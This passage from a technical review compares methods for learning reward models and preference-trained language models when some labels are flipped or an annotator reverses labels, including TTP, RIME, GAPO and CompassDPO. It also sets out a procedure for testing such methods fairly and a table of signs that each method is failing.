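TTP also had the advantage of knowing who gave each label. The results are good evidence that recording annotators' identities helps when someone may be reversing labels. They are weaker evidence about how MCP and RIME rank against other methods that receive only the labels.

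### Signed trust and the Dawid-Skene model

One experiment gave both methods the annotators' identities. The task was Walker-Walk, with two reliable annotators, two random ones and one reversed. Hosseini and colleagues kept TTP's reward network but replaced signed trust with the error model of Dawid and Skene. Each annotator now has a probability q of giving the label that the Bradley-Terry model would produce, and otherwise gives the opposite:

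P(y = 1) = qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)σ(−Δ)

This is the likelihood loss with a separate flip rate of 1 − q for each annotator. Since no pair has more than one label, the reward model's predictions replace the other people's votes used in the original method. A q near 0 can represent a reversed annotator, as negative trust can.

The Dawid-Skene version learned more slowly than TTP. After 200,000 training steps its return was about 400, while TTP's was above 800. Its return later levelled off at about 850, compared with 950 for TTP, and dropped to about 700 near the end of training.

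Besides using signed trust, TTP weights each annotator's labels by the size of their trust, which quickly reduces the influence of the random annotators. Without these weights, TTP levelled off at about 550, well below the Dawid-Skene version, so signed trust alone doesn't explain the difference. Adding similar weights to the Dawid-Skene version would show whether signed trust has an advantage of its own.

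Further runs on Walker-Walk suggest TTP learns more from a reversed annotator than from a random one. With 500 labels, the mixture of two reliable, two random and one reversed annotator gave a return of 533. Replacing the reversed annotator with a third random one lowered the return to 263. Averaged over four such swaps, the difference was 98 at 500 labels and 36 at 1,000, and disappeared by 3,000. Each figure comes from five runs, so the average is more trustworthy than the single pair.

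### When a robust method does worse

Li and colleagues compared RIME with PEBBLE and two other methods that have no protection against false labels. They flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels under several rules and ran each method five times. Their "magnitude" rule bases flips on how strongly the robot moves. Their "distance hybrid" rule flips the label when the two clips are similar and the reward model in training gives them similar scores.

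| Task | Errors | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 40% uniform | 234 | 309 |
| HalfCheetah | 40% distance hybrid | 280 | 0.04 |
| Hammer | 20% uniform | 1,608 | 2,616 |
| Hammer | 20% distance hybrid | 2,129 | 954 |
| Button Press | 40% uniform | 237 | 1,238 |
| Button Press | 40% magnitude | 252 | 2,907 |

On HalfCheetah and Hammer, RIME leads under uniform flips but falls behind under distance-hybrid errors at the same rate. On Button Press, its lead grows when the errors depend on the arm's movement, possibly because errors with an obvious pattern are easier to filter out. The standard deviations are large, often between 500 and 1,500 on Hammer, but RIME's drop on HalfCheetah is too large to be chance.

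RIME's threshold may explain the collapse. When the reward model gives two clips nearly equal scores, either label has a loss of about 0.69. The threshold in the earlier example was 2.35, so RIME would keep all such labels, including the false ones. If the model learns a wrong ranking from the false labels, correct labels start to have large losses. RIME then drops or reverses those correct labels, while PEBBLE keeps learning from them.

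This can't be the whole explanation. In another test, Li and colleagues flipped labels whose false versions had a small loss, which should have made them the hardest for RIME to detect. Returns were lower than with uniform flips on all three robot-arm tasks but higher on Walker, at 550 compared with 363 for a flip rate of 30%.

According to the abstract, methods without protection can outperform the robust one, RIME, "in the majority of settings". The supporting figures are for how often RIME failed to come first among four methods, which was 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. Four equally good methods would each fail to come first 75% of the time, so RIME did better than that on Walker and Quadruped.

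A direct comparison with PEBBLE is more informative, using the published averages for seven feature-dependent rules at four flip rates, or 28 cases per robot. PEBBLE had the higher return in 18 cases on HalfCheetah, 8 on Walker and 4 on Quadruped. Protection against uniform flips can therefore lower the return, but across the three robots in these tests it helped more often than it hurt.

RIME and PEBBLE weren't always trained on the same false labels. The distance-hybrid rule depends on the reward model being trained, which differs between the two methods, so it flips different pairs for each even at the same rate.

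The flip rate alone is also a poor guide to how much label noise harms learning. Li and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images and text, to compare images from a pole-balancing task. It chose wrongly on 45.8% of pairs, but the robot trained on its labels still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when labels were flipped uniformly at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little harm.

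A developer who knows where the errors fall can do better than RIME. Li and colleagues tested this on Walker, with errors concentrated on similar clips. They left out the most similar pairs, in proportion to the known flip rate, and got better results than with RIME alone. When they treated the rate as unknown and trained only on the least similar half of the pairs, filtering still helped at flip rates of 30% and 40%. Both versions require knowing which feature causes the errors, and Li and colleagues call this a strict assumption.

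### Flipped labels in language-model training

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) tested both random and length-dependent label flips in *Learning Where It Matters*. Their method, Geometric Anchor Preference Optimization (GAPO), takes a small trial step in the direction that most reduces the average margin in a batch. It measures how far each pair's margin falls, returns to the starting point, and trains with less weight on the pairs whose margins fell most. This roughly doubles the time per training step.

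One comparison used the language model Pythia-2.8B, trained on Anthropic's HH data with either random label flips or flips based on answer length that made the labels favour shorter answers. GAPO had the highest accuracy on test pairs in both cases. The main competing method was Dr. DPO, a variant of DPO designed to be robust to unreliable pairs. When at least 20% of labels were flipped based on length, Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO, much as RIME did worse than PEBBLE under some feature-dependent errors.

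A second test trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on UltraFeedback with 20% random flips. GAPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.8%, compared with 27.4% for Dr. DPO and 25.1% for SimPO, which is DPO without the fixed reference copy. GAPO's 0.4-point lead over Dr. DPO is too small to be meaningful, since its results on the original labels had a standard deviation of 0.7 points between training runs. Its lead over SimPO was 2.7 points, but that lead was larger without the added flips (35.7% to 32.1%). On this measure, GAPO scores higher than SimPO with or without the added flips, but there is no sign that it loses less when labels are false.

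GAPO's weights track false labels, but weakly. At the end of training with 20% of labels flipped at random, 30.1% of labels were flipped in the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, compared with 16.9% in the fifth with the highest weights. About 70% of the pairs that GAPO suppressed most therefore had their original labels.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, also used Pythia-2.8B but trained it to give safe answers. Their method starts with ordinary DPO. After the first 30% of training, it partly reverses the loss on the few pairs in each batch that contradict the model most. Throughout training, it also softens the largest losses. The researchers randomly flipped up to 30% of the training labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of about 30,000 comparisons, and left the test set unchanged. GPT-4.1 mini judged the win rates, and a safety classifier called MD-Judge counted unsafe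 answers. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Unsafe answers, no added flips | Unsafe answers, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 | 41.8 | 57.1 | 69.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 45.3 | 42.7 | 60.3 | 71.3 |
| Robust DPO | 46.5 | 43.0 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4 | 52.9 | 17.0 | 32.0 |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 | 55.1 | 13.0 | 22.1 |

The flipped labels lowered CompassDPO's win rate by 4.8 points and DPO's by only 2.4, but DPO had gained little even without the flips. The model's win rate was already 40.2% before any preference training. Relative to that baseline, the flips removed about 60% of DPO's gain, 56% of robust DPO's, and about a quarter of CompassDPO's and Dr. DPO's.

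CompassDPO's lead over Dr. DPO in win rate hardly changed, from 2.5 points with no added flips to 2.2 with 30%. Its lead on unsafe answers grew from 4 points to almost 10, which is better evidence that it tolerates false labels. But Liu and colleagues also used the test set to compare settings for CompassDPO, which may have inflated its scores.

In both language-model comparisons, the winning method's own authors ran the tests. Independent tests matter because a method can do well in its authors' experiments and poorly in a later rerun, as with robust DPO and RE-PO.

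### A procedure for a fair test

A test can separate the effect of the error pattern from that of the error rate by using several patterns with the same average rate. The three patterns below each make 20% of labels wrong. The last column shows the flip rate a developer would estimate by applying the formula for independent errors to how often two different annotators agree.

| Pattern | How to produce it | Estimated flip rate |
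|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Flip each label with probability 0.2 | 20% |
| Feature-dependent | Flip 65% of labels on a misleading quarter of pairs and 5% on the rest | 10% |
| Reversed annotator | Let one of five annotators reverse every label, with no errors from the others | 28% |

The estimates are wrong for two of the three patterns, and a fair test should keep them that way. A developer with real labels would enter the same wrong numbers. The test then runs as follows:

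1. Give every method the same total number of labels. A budget of 1,200 pays for 1,200 single labels or three votes on each of 400 pairs. Labels for estimating the flip rate or tuning settings come out of the same budget. The number of reward networks and the effort spent on tuning should also match.
2. Add a condition with no added errors. If a method's lead is just as large there, the lead isn't evidence of robustness.
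3. Produce the errors with a rule that ignores the reward model in training. With a fixed dataset, every method can then train on identical labels. In interactive learning, where each robot produces different clips, the rule at least stays the same.
4. Draw each error at random instead of flipping a fixed number per batch, so that some batches exceed HSBC's limit. Draw the annotator for each pair at random too. Two labels from each of five annotators would put exactly two false labels in every batch of ten, which is the condition that suits HSBC at γ = 0.2.
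5. Set ε and γ without looking at the true errors. Have two annotators label the same 200 pairs and give every method the resulting estimate. Under uniform flips at 20%, sampling error alone will spread these estimates from about 15% to 26%. Fix the rule for turning the estimate into γ before the first run.
6. Measure accuracy on held-out pairs with trustworthy labels, and report it separately for the misleading pairs. A model that has learned the misleading feature will be right on 75% of all pairs and on none of the misleading ones. Noisy held-out labels would rank it above a perfect model.
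7. Measure the final behaviour. For a robot this is the return under the true reward. For a language model it is the win rate according to people, or a judge that never saw the noisy labels, along with the average length of the answers.
8. Repeat each run at least ten times and report the spread. Compare each method with its own result without added errors and with the model before preference training.

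Comparing results under uniform flips and the reversed annotator also helps check the experiment itself. A method that ignores annotators' identities should do about equally well under both if it uses the same settings. A large gap suggests a mistake in the code or in how pairs are assigned to annotators.

A reward model's accuracy doesn't always predict how well the robot finally behaves, as in Wu's experiment with corrupted reward models. A robot mostly produces the behaviour that its reward model scores highest, which may be rare in the held-out pairs. If a reward model is accurate on those pairs but the robot trained on it fails, people should label some of the robot's final behaviour and add it to the test.

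### Signs of failure

An average score shows that a method failed but not how. Each method's training record contains more specific evidence, some of which is visible only in a simulation, where the true labels are known.

| Method | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Mixup, including MCP | Accuracy on trusted pairs falls late in training, while the training loss drops below the level that average mixed labels allow |
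| Conservative loss | Margins on clear pairs shrink, but the ranking is no better than with ordinary training |
| Unbiased loss | Margins keep growing and results vary widely between runs |
| RIME | Correct labels make up a growing share of the labels it drops or reverses |
| FA-DPO and RE-PO | Estimated error rates change greatly with the warmup or the starting value |
| Majority vote | Extra votes leave accuracy on trusted pairs unchanged or lower it |
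| TTP | Annotators who agree with the trusted labels receive negative trust |
| HSBC | No network passes the exact vote, or networks pass but rank trusted pairs badly |
| GAPO and CompassDPO | The pairs with reduced influence are mostly correct but unusual |

If no network passes in HSBC, γ is probably too low for the number of false labels, or the networks can't express what the annotators want. If networks pass easily but rank trusted pairs badly, γ may be too high, or the label errors may depend on a feature, in which case changing γ won't help.

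With human labels, a few hundred trusted pairs are enough to detect several of these problems. For TTP, twenty pairs per annotator would usually be enough, because a consistently reversed annotator will contradict the trusted label on nearly all of them. For RIME, a developer can mix trusted pairs into the training data and count how many the filter rejects.

Testing six methods on the three error patterns and a condition without added errors, with ten repetitions each, takes 240 runs. A developer who can't do that many should drop methods before error patterns, because the best method can depend on the pattern. On Hammer, RIME did best with uniform flips and PEBBLE did best with distance-hybrid errors.
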